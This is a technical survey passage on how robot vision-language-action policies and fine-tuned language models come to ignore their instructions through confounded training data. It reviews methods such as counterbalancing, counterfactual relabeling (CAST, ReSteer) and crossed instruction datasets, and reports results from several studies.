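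More direct evidence that trained policies depend on familiar wording comes from an earlier version of the audit, *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, by Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues. When they had a language model rephrase the instructions for ten LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 66 to 32 percent. Some of the new versions used different nouns, such as "cup" for "mug", so unfamiliar vocabulary may account for part of the drop. Coping well with visual changes also does not guarantee that a policy will cope well with rephrased instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Cosmos Policy ranked second for coping with general disturbances such as camera shifts, but fifth on paraphrased instructions.

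Generating varied wordings is now easy. For *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a language model wrote ten candidates for each task and type of paraphrase, and a second model judged whether to keep each one, seeing only the candidate and the original. One of the resulting paraphrases begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl". Paraphrasing each goal separately adds variety but can leave wording correlated with the goal. If the drawer requests get twenty wordings and the cup requests keep their original one, an unusual sentence predicts that the request is for the drawer. The engineer should write a set of sentence patterns and use each of them equally often with every goal.

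### Features that nobody thought of

An engineer can counterbalance only the features she has thought of. She may balance the cameras and the wording but never notice that she wore a watch whenever she demonstrated the cup. Missing one feature can do serious harm even when the others do little. Gerigk and colleagues trained a real robot to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, then asked for the opposite. One version of SmolVLA, a small VLA, followed the colour instead of the instruction in 17.5 percent of those trials. When the purple-cup recordings also had a blue towel in the background, the same model followed the cues in every trial.

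Drawing the goal at random once the scene is ready also protects against features she has not listed, though in a small dataset some can still match the goal by chance. Suppose an image contains a thousand unrelated details, each as likely to be present as absent. With ten recordings split between two goals, about two of those details would separate the goals perfectly by chance. With twenty recordings, the expected number is 0.002.

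The order in which tasks are recorded can make irrelevant features predict the task. Xing and colleagues describe a sub-dataset from a Berkeley laboratory in which people moving around changed the background over time while the tasks also changed, so the background came to predict the task. In another sub-dataset, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but had no connection with the tasks, and they judge it harmless. Shuffling the tasks within each session would have weakened the link between background and task in the Berkeley data. Shuffling can't remove cues that the goal itself creates, such as an operator standing closer to the sink because she knows the next task involves the cup.

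The engineer can also look for leaks by training a classifier to guess the goal from the opening image. If it beats chance on recordings from sessions it wasn't trained on, something in the scene predicts the goal, and she can cover parts of the image until the guesses get worse. The policy may not rely on that leak, however. Gerigk and colleagues found that simple classifiers could still identify the task from the image features of policies that had largely stopped taking the shortcut. To check whether the policy relies on a leak, she needs to hold back some pairings of scene and goal for testing. Testing in a different room with a different operator breaks many unnoticed links at once. If the robot competently does the wrong job there, it has probably learned a shortcut, even if she doesn't yet know which.

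Tracing such failures back to the training data can identify their cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulled books from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of the target book and vertically if something did. The two movements were equally common in the training data, but horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should have pulled vertically, and it succeeded only 44 percent of the time. A method called Cupid found that the demonstrations contributing most to the failures were the horizontal pulls against white. Rebalancing the data raised success to 84 percent. Nobody had to guess in advance that the background mattered, but the problem showed up only because the robot was tested against white when a vertical pull was correct.

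## Adding missing combinations to existing robot data

The engineer can choose goals at random only for recordings she has yet to make. For existing recordings, she can still write new instructions, and software can add movements that nobody demonstrated. The methods below keep the images and change the instructions or movements paired with them, whereas Xing and colleagues edited the images themselves.

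### Hindsight labels and counterfactual labels

Suppose she inherits 50 recordings from the blue kitchen. The robot opens the drawer in every one, and none has an instruction. She could watch each recording and add a hindsight label, which is an instruction that the robot's movements would have satisfied, such as "open the drawer" or "pull the top drawer all the way out". Or she could add a counterfactual label, which pairs a new instruction with a new action. For example, she could take the first image from a recording, write "wash the cup", and attach movements that would have washed it.

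Hindsight labels can't make the instruction necessary in this kitchen, because relabeling doesn't change the recorded actions. The information the instruction adds about the action, I(A;L|S), can't exceed H(A|S), the uncertainty about the action once the scene is known. All 50 recordings show the same job, so H(A|S) is 0 and the instruction adds nothing, however accurate or varied its wording. If she adds 10 recordings of washing the cup, the instruction adds 0.65 bits, and with 50 it adds 1 bit.

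Hindsight labels help when the robot did different things in similar scenes. If half of the recordings had shown the cup, accurate labels would have supplied the full bit with no new movements. Counterfactual labels are certain to raise I(A;L|S) only if the existing recordings all show one action and the new instruction goes with a different one. In a kitchen that already has two equally common goals, adding many more examples of one of them would lower I(A;L|S).

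Hindsight labels also reverse the usual causal order. When a person demonstrates a task on request, the request causes the movement, whereas a hindsight label is written in response to the movement and could not have affected it. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;L|S) does not distinguish between the two orders, and a network can learn to follow instructions from either kind of data. But someone who writes labels afterwards knows the outcome. Suppose a robot rolls towards a closed door, a passer-by happens to open it, and the robot goes through. The natural hindsight label is "go through the door". A policy trained on that recording learns to drive at closed doors when someone asks it to go through them.

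### How CAST adds new endings

Glossop and colleagues designed their method, CAST, for recordings with few or no labels. They applied it to a collection of recordings without instructions, made indoors and outdoors by several wheeled and walking robots. CAST works in five steps.

1. A simple program splits each recording wherever the robot's heading changes sharply. It gives each segment one of six atomic commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. It uses only the robot's movements, not the images.
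2. A small network, the atomic policy, learns to produce the next eight movements from an image and an atomic command. It needs the command to know which way to go and the image to avoid collisions.
3. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looks at the images and writes hindsight labels for the whole recording. It then discards the labels that contradict the atomic commands.
4. At each boundary between segments, which Glossop and colleagues call a decision point, the same model proposes something else the robot could have done. Where the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, it might propose going to a door on the left. It also names the atomic command that would begin this alternative.
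5. The atomic policy turns that command into eight movements, which become a new ending for the recording.

The result is a set of training triples, each with an image, a new instruction and new movements. The new instruction also applies to the original recording up to the decision point, so the old and new instructions are paired with the same movements before that point and different movements from then on.

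There is no footage of the new endings, so the policy trains only on movements that begin at a real image. After filtering, 16,000 of the 65,000 recordings remained, with 65,000 hindsight labels and 86,000 counterfactual endings. Glossop and colleagues used this data to fine-tune a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters.

### What the lower bound requires

The floor under I(A;L|S) mentioned earlier explains why the method uses atomic commands. If C is the atomic command,

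I(A;L|S) ≥ H(C|S) − H(C|L,S)

The right-hand side is the information the instruction gives about the command. It can't be greater than the information the instruction gives about the movement, because anyone who knows the movement can work out the command.

Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the original recording turned right, and CAST adds a left turn and a path straight ahead, so that the three are equally common. H(C|S) is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every instruction makes clear which way to go, H(C|L,S) is 0 and the instruction adds at least 1.58 bits. If the left and right turns both carry the instruction "go to the door", because there is a door on each side, H(C|L,S) is 0.67 bits and the lower bound falls to 0.92 bits. Proposing several commands at each decision point raises H(C|S), and giving each command its own instruction lowers H(C|L,S).

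The bound holds only for a command computed from the finished movement. For the added endings, however, the command comes first and the atomic policy produces the movement from it. If the policy moved straight ahead regardless of the command, varied commands would not produce varied movements. Glossop and colleagues report that the policy follows its commands very well, and they describe the connection between their method and the bound as heuristic.

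The bound also does not guarantee that every part of the instruction matters. In "turn right at the orange table", the first two words can supply all the information about the command, so a policy could learn those words without learning to find the table. Ruling this out requires testing the policy on requests that name a landmark but no direction.

### Results for navigation

Glossop and colleagues tested 27 requests, five times each, in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. Most requests named a landmark but no direction, such as "move to the orange chair". They compared the full method with the same model trained on hindsight labels alone. They also tested a setup in which a vision-language model chose atomic commands while the robot was driving, and a policy that was trained on the CAST data but had no pretrained vision-language model. The totals below are sums of their results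 for the individual requests.

| Type of request | CAST | Hindsight labels alone | Commands chosen while driving | CAST data, no pretrained vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24/45 | 7/45 | 7/45 | 18/45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27/45 | 2/45 | 8/45 | 8/45 |
| Move relative to something | 17/45 | 14/45 | 11/45 | 18/45 |
| All | 68/135 (50%) | 23/135 (17%) | 26/135 (19%) | 44/135 (33%) |

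The paper's text gives the advantage of counterfactual labels over hindsight labels as 27 percentage points, but these totals give 33. Either figure is large, and the two policies differed only in whether their training data included counterfactual labels. The policy in the last column was trained on counterfactual labels but lacked the pretrained model's knowledge of images and language. It still succeeded almost twice as often as the pretrained model trained without those labels.

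The CAST policy's advantage nearly disappears for requests to move relative to something, mainly because of two requests about a pillar. The policy trained only on hindsight labels succeeded in all five trials of "move to the left of the pillar" and all five of "move to the right of the pillar", while the CAST policy succeeded in one of each. If both requests began from the same place, a policy that ignored its instructions could not have succeeded at both, so hindsight labels had evidently taught the policy something about left and right.

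Glossop and colleagues also ran an existing system, CoNVOI, which uses a vision-language model to pick a path through a numbered grid and a laser scanner to fit that path to the surroundings. CoNVOI succeeded in 38 of 90 indoor trials, compared with 51 for CAST. It did about as well as CAST at reaching objects but much worse at moving along them.

When a person walked in front of the robot, the CAST policy's success on six hallway requests fell from 63 percent to around 40. It usually avoided the person but often failed to resume its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the lack of images from the new endings, which means the training data shows how an alternative begins but not what follows.

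### Robot arms and faulty labels

Glossop and colleagues then applied CAST to the 60,000 recordings of a robot arm in BridgeData V2, which already have instructions. They used Gemini to generate alternative instructions, such as "put the corn on the plate" for a recording whose instruction was "put the corn in the pot". An existing policy that follows short commands supplied the movements. This produced 500,000 counterfactual instructions and actions.

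With only the relevant objects on the table, the policy trained on this data succeeded in 35 of 60 trials and the standard policy in 32. With other objects present, the first policy succeeded in 32 trials (the paper prints 35, but its six rows add up to 32) and the standard policy in 19. One would expect this pattern if counterfactual labels mainly improve the use of instructions, because a policy can infer the task from the scene only when there is nothing else to pick up.

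The results for single requests are more revealing. With other objects present, the standard policy never put the mushroom in the pot or on the cloth in ten attempts each, but it put the mushroom on the plate 8 times out of 10. The CAST policy managed 8, 2 and 4. A robot that favours plates would produce the standard policy's scores, and its high score for the plate would then say little about whether it follows instructions. (Glossop and colleagues describe it as often wavering between the options.)

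Many of the labels in the navigation data are wrong. Eleven people checked 440 of them and judged about 60 percent of the hindsight labels and 70 percent of the counterfactual labels correct. The harm depends heavily on the type of error. At a junction with two equally common turns, an instruction that named the wrong turn 30 percent of the time would add only 0.12 bits of information about the turn instead of 1. Most of the errors were less damaging than that. Gemini usually identified the objects and the direction of movement correctly but got the relation between them wrong, for example by writing that the robot moved along a path when it had left the path. Some of the counterfactual endings would probably have led to a collision. The trained policy still avoided obstacles well, perhaps because most of the movements it was trained on came from real driving.

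### When the arm gives the goal away

Even in LIBERO-Goal, which has ten goals in one scene, the instruction is necessary only at the start of a task. The robot is part of the scene, so once its arm is moving toward a goal, the arm's position indicates which goal it is and the instruction is redundant again.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* that more demonstrations of the same kind can't fix this. Any policy can be altered so that, whenever the scene fits only one of the recorded instructions, it replaces the instruction it receives with that one. The altered policy behaves differently from the original only when the instruction contradicts the scene. The demonstrations contain no such case, so both policies have exactly the same loss. This is the same argument as in the example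 of the two kitchens, except that the cue is the position of the arm instead of the colour of the walls.

The proof shows only that training permits a policy to ignore a change of instruction. To test whether policies do this in practice, Li and colleagues used two LIBERO tasks with the same layout and two identical bowls. They told the robot to fetch one bowl and then, after a certain number of control steps, told it to fetch the other.

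| Step at which the instruction changed | π0 fetched the new bowl | π0.5 fetched the new bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40/40 | 40/40 |
| 5 | 36/40 | 39/40 |
| 10 | 11/40 | 18/40 |
| 15 | 0/40 | 2/40 |

When the instruction stayed the same, the gripper typically closed on the bowl between steps 37 and 51, so the robot had stopped responding to new instructions well before it touched anything. At step 0, a simple classifier could not identify the target bowl from the models' image features, because the scenes were identical. By step 10, it was right at least 96 percent of the time. New instructions therefore stopped working at about the time the image began to show which bowl the original instruction referred to.

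A second comparison supports this explanation. In LIBERO-Goal, Li and colleagues sometimes changed which object π0.5 should handle and sometimes changed only where it should put the same bowl. When the object changed at step 40, π0.5 succeeded in 7 of 48 trials. When only the destination changed, it succeeded in all 48 trials with changes up to that step, and it began to fail in most trials only when the change came at step 80, when it was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination. While the arm is reaching for a bowl, its position shows which object it will pick up but not where it will put it, and the policy still responded to the new destination in the instruction.

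Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with a classifier, which could identify the instruction from the image only after the robot had grasped or moved something. Their scenes and models were different, so the exact moment probably depends on how quickly the tasks' paths separate.

An unfamiliar starting position could also explain some of these failures. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, found evidence for both explanations. They gave three models two different instructions for the same image and measured the difference between the resulting movements. Just before contact with an object, the difference was between a tenth and a hundredth of its size at the start of the approach. These positions were familiar from the old task, yet the new instruction had almost no effect.

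The robot's position also matters. When Wang and colleagues let the robot finish one task and then asked for another, it succeeded at the second between 3 and 50 percent of the time, depending on which task it had just finished. It did worse the further its gripper was from the angle the new task required. When they changed OpenVLA-OFT's instruction at step 30, it completed the new task in 5 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when they also moved the arm to a position from which demonstrators of the new task had grasped the object. The added data therefore need to show different actions for different instructions at the same position, and how to get from there to a position where the new task can continue.

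A few examples may not be enough. The policy in *DeRail* often failed to stop when told to remain still, even though it had trained on 100 recordings of the robot doing so from positions all over the workspace. Each recording lasted 20 steps, for a total of 2,000, while the LIBERO-Goal data contain 500 full demonstrations of the robot continuing with its task.

### Estimating how much an instruction changes the movement

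To add data where it is most needed, an engineer has to find the states in which changing the instruction has little effect. Chen and colleagues measured this effect directly in LIBERO-Goal. They started each of the ten tasks, stopped at regular intervals during the first 100 steps, changed the instruction to each of the nine others, and ran every combination ten times. The steerability score is the average success rate over these trials. The low results mentioned earlier are steerability scores of 0.25 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.30 for MolmoAct and 0.40 for π0.5. Scoring one policy this way takes about 18,000 trials, which is too many to run on a real robot.

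Their cheaper alternative estimates I(A;L|S = s), the information that the instruction adds about the policy's own action in one state. The robot doesn't have to finish any tasks. At a given state, they sample 32 short sequences of movements for each instruction, and then estimate two entropies:

Î = Ĥ(A|s) − average over l of Ĥ(A|s,l)

Ĥ(A|s,l) measures the spread of the samples for one instruction, and Ĥ(A|s) measures the spread when the samples for all the instructions are pooled. If the arm always moves left for "open the drawer" and right for "wash the cup", the spread is small for each instruction but large for the pooled samples, so the estimate is high. If the arm moves left for both, pooling doesn't change the spread, so the estimate is near zero.

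Chen and colleagues place a small bell curve on each sample and add the curves together to get a smooth probability density, from which they calculate the entropy. They use this method because movements are continuous, so they can't count how often each one occurs. The method works badly with many dimensions, so they describe each sequence of movements only by where it would take the robot relative to its current position.

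This measurement is causal, unlike the same measure applied to a dataset. The tester gives every instruction in the same state, so any difference between the sets of movements, apart from sampling error, is an effect of the instruction.

Across several models and training methods, the estimate correlated with the steerability score at 0.74, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in that score. Among versions of π0.5 alone, the correlation was above 0.9. The comparison lists only six policies, so both figures are rough.

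A high value is necessary for switching if a successful switch has to change the robot's movements immediately, as the proof described earlier shows. But it is not sufficient, because the robot imagined earlier, which always does the other job, would get the highest possible value and fail every time.

Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by Ĥ(A|s) to correct for policies whose movements vary a lot. The division would not detect the robot that swaps its two jobs, because the instruction still accounts for all of the variation in what it does. An engineer can use the estimate to decide where to add data, but she has to check whether the robot completes its tasks to find out whether the new data helped.

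### Generating a change of task

Chen and colleagues built a method called ReSteer on this estimate. It creates recordings in which the robot switches from one task to another partway through. ReSteer divides every demonstration into pre-grasp, carrying and placing stages. It picks a state from one task, preferring those with low estimates, then searches another task's demonstrations for a state in the same stage that the arm can reach by a short path. A controller moves the arm in a straight line from the first state to the second. The policy then continues under the new instruction, and if it completes the task, ReSteer adds the whole sequence to the training data.

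Suppose the robot is reaching for the drawer when the new instruction is to wash the cup. In the original data, the arm always keeps reaching for the drawer from that position. The generated recording shows it moving from there to a point above the cup and then grasping the cup. The data now include two instructions for the same position, each with its own movement, which the original demonstrations lacked.

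After training on these recordings, the policy attempts more task changes, and Chen and colleagues then train it again on its own successful attempts. In simulation, the generated recordings alone raised π0.5's steerability score by 8.8 percentage points, and the full method raised it by about 11. They also tested a version modelled on CAST that used only the beginning of each generated movement. It helped, but less than the complete sequences did. This is consistent with what happened to the CAST robot after someone walked in front of it.

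The 11-point increase raises the score from 0.40 to about 0.51, so roughly half of the changes still failed. Li and colleagues got a much larger improvement on switching between their two identical bowls, which is far easier to cover in training data than 90 ordered pairs of tasks. They generated 589 episodes of these switches and trained π0.5 on them by ordinary imitation. Its success rate when the instruction changed between steps 12 and 42 rose from 1.2 to 85.2 percent. A modified network, in which the instruction could affect the movement only by first picking out the named bowl in the image, reached 92.1 percent. According to their proof, more demonstrations without instruction changes could not have guaranteed any improvement.

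Chen and colleagues also tested a real robot arm in a small kitchen with an oven, a shelf, a sink and a drawer. They compared the original π0.5, a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of four tasks, and one also trained on generated changes of task.

| | Original π0.5 | Demonstrations only | With generated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 21% | 90% | 85% |
| Changes of task | 7% | 33% | 73% |

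Ordinary fine-tuning made the robot good at each task but improved its ability to switch between them much less. For example, it switched from storing a tea bag to picking up a bowl in 20 percent of trials after ordinary fine-tuning and in 100 percent with the generated data. The small drop in single-task success came from closing the oven, where success fell from 100 to 80 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the generated movements, which are harder to imitate than the demonstrations.

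The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Success rates on the five task changes that the paper lists separately average 40 percent before and 93 percent after, rather than 33 and 73. Two of the five also received the extra round of training on the robot's own successes because they had the lowest scores. Success at least doubled on either set of figures.

### Synthetic actions, dropped objects and cost

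ReSteer runs each generated movement on a robot or in a simulator and adds only the successful attempts to the dataset. CAST doesn't test its generated endings by driving them, so one that leads into a wall stays in the data unless somebody notices. However, keeping only successes favors the changes that the policy can already make easily.

*DeRail* tested whether better attempts make better training data. Its method compares the policy's actions under the new instruction with those under competing ones, then exaggerates the difference. In a simulated scene with three blocks and a button, π0.5 initially completed 23.3 percent of early task changes. Training on its own unaided successes raised this to 32.5 percent, while training on the same number of successes obtained with exaggeration raised it to 57.1 percent. Neither trained policy used exaggeration during the test. For later changes,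 which were absent from the new training data, the figures were 5.8, 8.3 and 23.8 percent.

A successful trial can also hide unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues tried two ways of moving the arm to a better position after a change of instruction, without any training. If the robot was already holding the old bowl, both methods opened the gripper and dropped it, and the trial still counted as a success if the new bowl reached the plate. Chen and colleagues give a similar example of a robot letting go of something above a fragile surface, and suggest that a robot should be able to postpone an unsafe request or ask about it. The right action for "wash the cup" in training data therefore depends on what the robot is holding. If it is holding a full bowl, the counterfactual action should begin by putting the bowl down, and an engineer who checks only whether the cup ends up clean will not notice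 if that step is missing.

The amount of data needed to cover every change between tasks grows quickly, since n tasks have n(n − 1) possible changes. For the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, the generated data were 64 percent as large as the original dataset. Covering every pair may not be necessary. When Chen and colleagues used only five pairs of tasks, success rose by 3.9 percentage points on those pairs and by 3.7 on the others. This suggests the policy learned something general about changing tasks, though the gains are small. Choosing states by their low estimates helped only slightly. In a test on the real robot with 50 generated recordings, it led to 80 percent success, compared with 75 percent for states chosen at random.

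For some robots, one solution requires no new training data. Li and colleagues wrote a script that opens the gripper and returns the arm to its starting position whenever the instruction changes. The policy then begins the new task as usual. This succeeded in 84 percent of trials with π0 and 90 percent with π0.5. It works because the starting position is the only place in the original demonstrations where the policy needed the instruction to determine what to do. The movement is abrupt, and the robot needs a clear path back and nothing breakable in its gripper.

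## Task instructions in language-model fine-tuning data

If a company fine-tunes a language model only on contracts to summarise and complaints to answer, the model can learn to infer the task from the type of text and ignore the instruction. In many datasets, a film review always comes with a request to rate it, and a passage followed by a question comes with an instruction to answer the question from the passage.

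### One text, four requests

Crossing instructions with inputs takes less work for text than for robots, because nobody has to reset a physical scene. For example, at least four requests make sense for the hotel review "The room was spotless, but street noise kept us awake until three," and each needs a different answer.

| Instruction | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Classify this review as positive, negative or mixed. | Mixed |
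| Translate this review into French. | La chambre était impeccable, mais le bruit de la rue nous a tenus éveillés jusqu'à trois heures. |
| List the guest's complaints. | Street noise until three in the morning |
| Write a one-sentence reply from the manager. | We are sorry about the noise and would gladly give you a room at the back next time. |

If the dataset pairs each review with all four requests equally often, the request can't be predicted from the review, and the instruction adds 2 bits of information. The company could do the same with its contracts and complaints by asking for summaries, replies and translations of both.

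Those 2 bits are a small part of the loss when answers are long. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer so far. Once the answer begins "La chambre", the task is obviously translation, and the instruction barely helps predict the remaining words. The robot's arm revealed its goal in the same way. If an answer has 100 tokens and each adds about 1 bit to the loss, a model that ignores the instruction has a loss only about 2 percent higher than one that uses it.

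### Early tests of instruction tuning

In 2023, two teams tested whether instruction tuning teaches models to use their instructions. Both used Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of hundreds of language tasks, each with one written definition and many texts. They trained models on about 750 of the tasks and tested them on others.

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) gave T5, a 770-million-parameter model, prompts containing a task definition, two solved examples and a text. They trained and tested it with the original definitions, with simplified ones, and with none. The simplified definitions listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks and were blank for tasks that require writing. T5 did almost as well with the simplified definitions as with the originals. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, simplifying the definitions lowered classification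 accuracy from 59.2 to 56.6 percent.

A second experiment kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had the right format and a wrong answer. With 50 or fewer training items per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the model trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng also calculated that a random guess among the permitted labels would be right 42.6 percent of the time. The untuned T5 was right about 13 percent of the time, and tuning it on one item per task raised that to 43 percent. Most of this improvement probably came from learning the answer format, because the share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27 to 97 percent. With 200 items per task the model reached 52 percent, so it eventually learned more than the format.

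In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the contents of each definition into eight categories and retrained three models with different categories removed. They also trained some models with no definitions and others with the words of each definition in random order. The scores below measure how closely the models' answers overlap with reference answers, from 0 to 100.

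| Model | Parameters | Full definition | Words shuffled | No definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 400 million | 40.2 | 39.7 | 38.6 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 47.6 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 53.6 | 48.6 | 44.3 |

Including the task definition raised the smallest model's score by 1.5 points and the largest model's by 9.4, so even in 2023 the claim that models don't use their instructions was less true of larger models.

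In their best-known result, Yin and colleagues deleted about 60 percent of the words in the definitions, and T5-XL's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their program deleted a phrase only if the model's score did not fall. The shortened definitions therefore kept the words the model needed and could still specify the task. The program kept 80 percent of the explanations of what each label means but only about a third of the descriptions of the input, which the model was given anyway.

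Both studies also left solved examples in the prompt when they removed the definition. Either the examples or the definition alone was often enough to identify the task. So these experiments show that the definitions were largely redundant in this dataset, but not that the models couldn't use them.

One of Yin and colleagues' results fits the crossing principle well. Removing the explanations of a task's labels lowered performance by 13.2 points when the labels had already appeared in the training tasks, and by 6.1 points when they were new. They suggest that a familiar label, such as "yes", means different things in different tasks, so the model needs the explanation to determine which meaning applies.

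### Many tasks for each text

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that instruction datasets are usually built either by collecting many texts for each instruction or by writing instructions that need no text, such as a request to name the world's highest mountain. Their dataset, MUFFIN, instead has about 46 instructions for each of 1,463 texts.

To write the instructions, ChatGPT listed features of a text and proposed tasks based on each one. GPT-4 also picked out existing human-written instructions that suited the text. ChatGPT then wrote the answers, for a total of 68,014 examples. Two graduate students checked 200 of these and judged 72.5 percent correct in every respect. A filter removed instructions worded too much like another for the same text, though differently worded instructions can still have the same goal.

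Lou and colleagues trained T5 models on MUFFIN and on other datasets, and tested them on four benchmarks. The table gives some of the results for the models with 11 billion parameters. "Written" means that the model had to write out the right option, and "ranked" means that it only had to give that option the highest probability. The last column averages all eight measures, including those not shown.

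| Training data | Super-NaturalInstructions test | MMLU, written | MMLU, ranked | T0-Eval, written | T0-Eval, ranked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFFIN (many tasks per text) | 48.3 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions (many texts per task) | 45.5 | 22.4 | 34.4 | 41.9 | 43.4 | 36.1 |
| Dynosaur (many texts per task) | 46.4 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 35.5 |
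| Self-Instruct (no separate text) | 36.5 | 32.5 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 48.6 | 36.6 |
| Alpaca (no separate text) | 39.6 | 8.1 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 54.5 | 30.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (many texts per task, human-written) | 47.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The model trained on MUFFIN scored on average at least 8 points higher than models trained on any other machine-written dataset. Raters who didn't know which model had written each answer accepted 41.8 percent of the MUFFIN model's answers, compared with 34.4 percent for the best of the other models.

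It is hard to tell how much of this comes from crossing. On T0-Eval, MUFFIN's lead over Alpaca is 23 points when the model has to write the answer and less than 1 point when it only has to rank the options, so much of that lead comes from the answer format. Lou and colleagues turned many of MUFFIN's tasks into multiple-choice questions, and both MMLU and T0-Eval consist of such questions. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data, adding the multiple-choice versions raised the score on held-out tasks from 37.5 to 41.2. The human-written dataset, which has the uncrossed design, still did better than MUFFIN on average. A fair test would use the same writers and the same kinds of task, and vary only the number of tasks paired with each text.

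### Training on answers alone

The best evidence against the need for crossed data comes from models that learned to follow instructions from data containing no instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 1,030 prompts with good answers, replaced every prompt with a blank, and trained two models on the answers, a method called response tuning. A judge model then compared these models' responses to ordinary requests with those of models trained on both the prompts and the answers.

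The response-tuned version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of these comparisons, and the untuned model won 2.4 percent. A win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality. For OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, the rates were 43.7 and 4.7 percent. Some training answers begin by restating the request, which could have taught the models to connect requests with answers, but removing these restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged.

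Hewitt and colleagues also explained why this works. They gave the untuned Llama an instruction and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a good answer to a different instruction. The right answer was more probable 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent after instruction tuning. So the untuned model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave other kinds of text, such as a list of further questions, a higher probability than either answer. Response tuning made answers in general more likely. Even three handwritten rules that adjusted the untuned model's word probabilities, without any training, raised its win rate to 24.4 percent.

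An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models and human raters. The raters found 90 percent of the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B's answers acceptable. But the response-tuned models followed instructions less precisely. On requests with several requirements, a response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 69 percent of the requirements, against 77 percent for the same model trained on instruction-response pairs. Asked to put keywords after each question and separate them with semicolons, the response-tuned model put them before the question and used commas.

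By the earlier definition, the instruction added 0 bits in this training data, yet the trained models used it. Pretraining can therefore supply the dependence on instructions that a robot engineer has to build into her recordings. But response tuning removes the whole prompt, including any text to work on, so the input contains nothing the model could learn to use as a shortcut for predicting the answer. The company's model is given a complaint whenever it has to write a reply, so it could learn such a shortcut.

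### When fine-tuning wears the dependence away

Crossing may matter only when fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues also provide some evidence on this. They fine-tuned models, each on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from titles or solving maths problems, and then gave them ordinary requests. Llama-2 models trained on poems, recipes, maths or short programs mostly gave ordinary answers, and won between 14.6 and 23.7 percent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. But a model trained on records of chess games won 2.1 percent, and answered almost everything with a chess game, including a question about how US states got their names.

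The maths model behaved as it had in training when a request resembled its training problems. It answered most other requests normally, except that it ended with four hash marks and a number, as the training solutions did. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on contracts and complaints might handle a request about a poem well but fail when asked to summarise a complaint.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested for this kind of failure more directly. They fine-tuned seven models on records of agents doing household tasks, science experiments and online shopping in simulated text environments. Every record included a full description of the task. At several points during training, they tested the models by replacing the task in the prompt with one for which the recorded next action would be wrong, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In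 most settings, the models gave the recorded action more often as training went on.

In one case, a model was holding a phone beside a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. The model restated the task correctly, then put the phone in the drawer. Its training examples began by restating the task, but learning to repeat an instruction did not ensure that the model would follow it.

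Some of the increase may reflect greater competence rather than neglect of the task, because a model that has not yet learned which actions the environment accepts will seldom produce the recorded one, whatever the task. Liu and colleagues also found that the models' attention shifted from the task description to the current observation as training continued. Attention here means the weight the network gives each part of its input, which is only a rough guide to what determines the output.

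Still, these results suggest that fine-tuning data can weaken the effect of instructions without contradicting them. The recorded actions always suited the tasks, but the preceding steps were often enough to predict the next action without the task. Fine-tuning on robot data can similarly erode the language ability that a VLA gained in pretraining. So pretraining gives a language model an advantage that robots mostly lack, but confounded fine-tuning can remove some of it.

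### Habitual tasks in newer models

To find out whether a model falls back on the usual task, one can give it a familiar input with an unusual request. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to give the opposite of a review's sentiment, or to double the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on items that the model got right under the usual instruction:

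failure rate = P(usual answer to the unusual request, given a correct answer to the usual request)

The table shows the results for five sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model family, on one dataset for each task.

| Parameters | Pick a wrong option | Give the opposite sentiment | Double the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
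| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The two smallest models could do the first two tasks well and almost always did them in the usual way, while the largest model rarely did them that way. The small models' figures in the last column are based on very few items, because these models solved fewer than a tenth of these sums. Results also varied widely between wordings, which the averages don't show. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57 percent over three wordings of the same request, with a standard deviation of 47 points.

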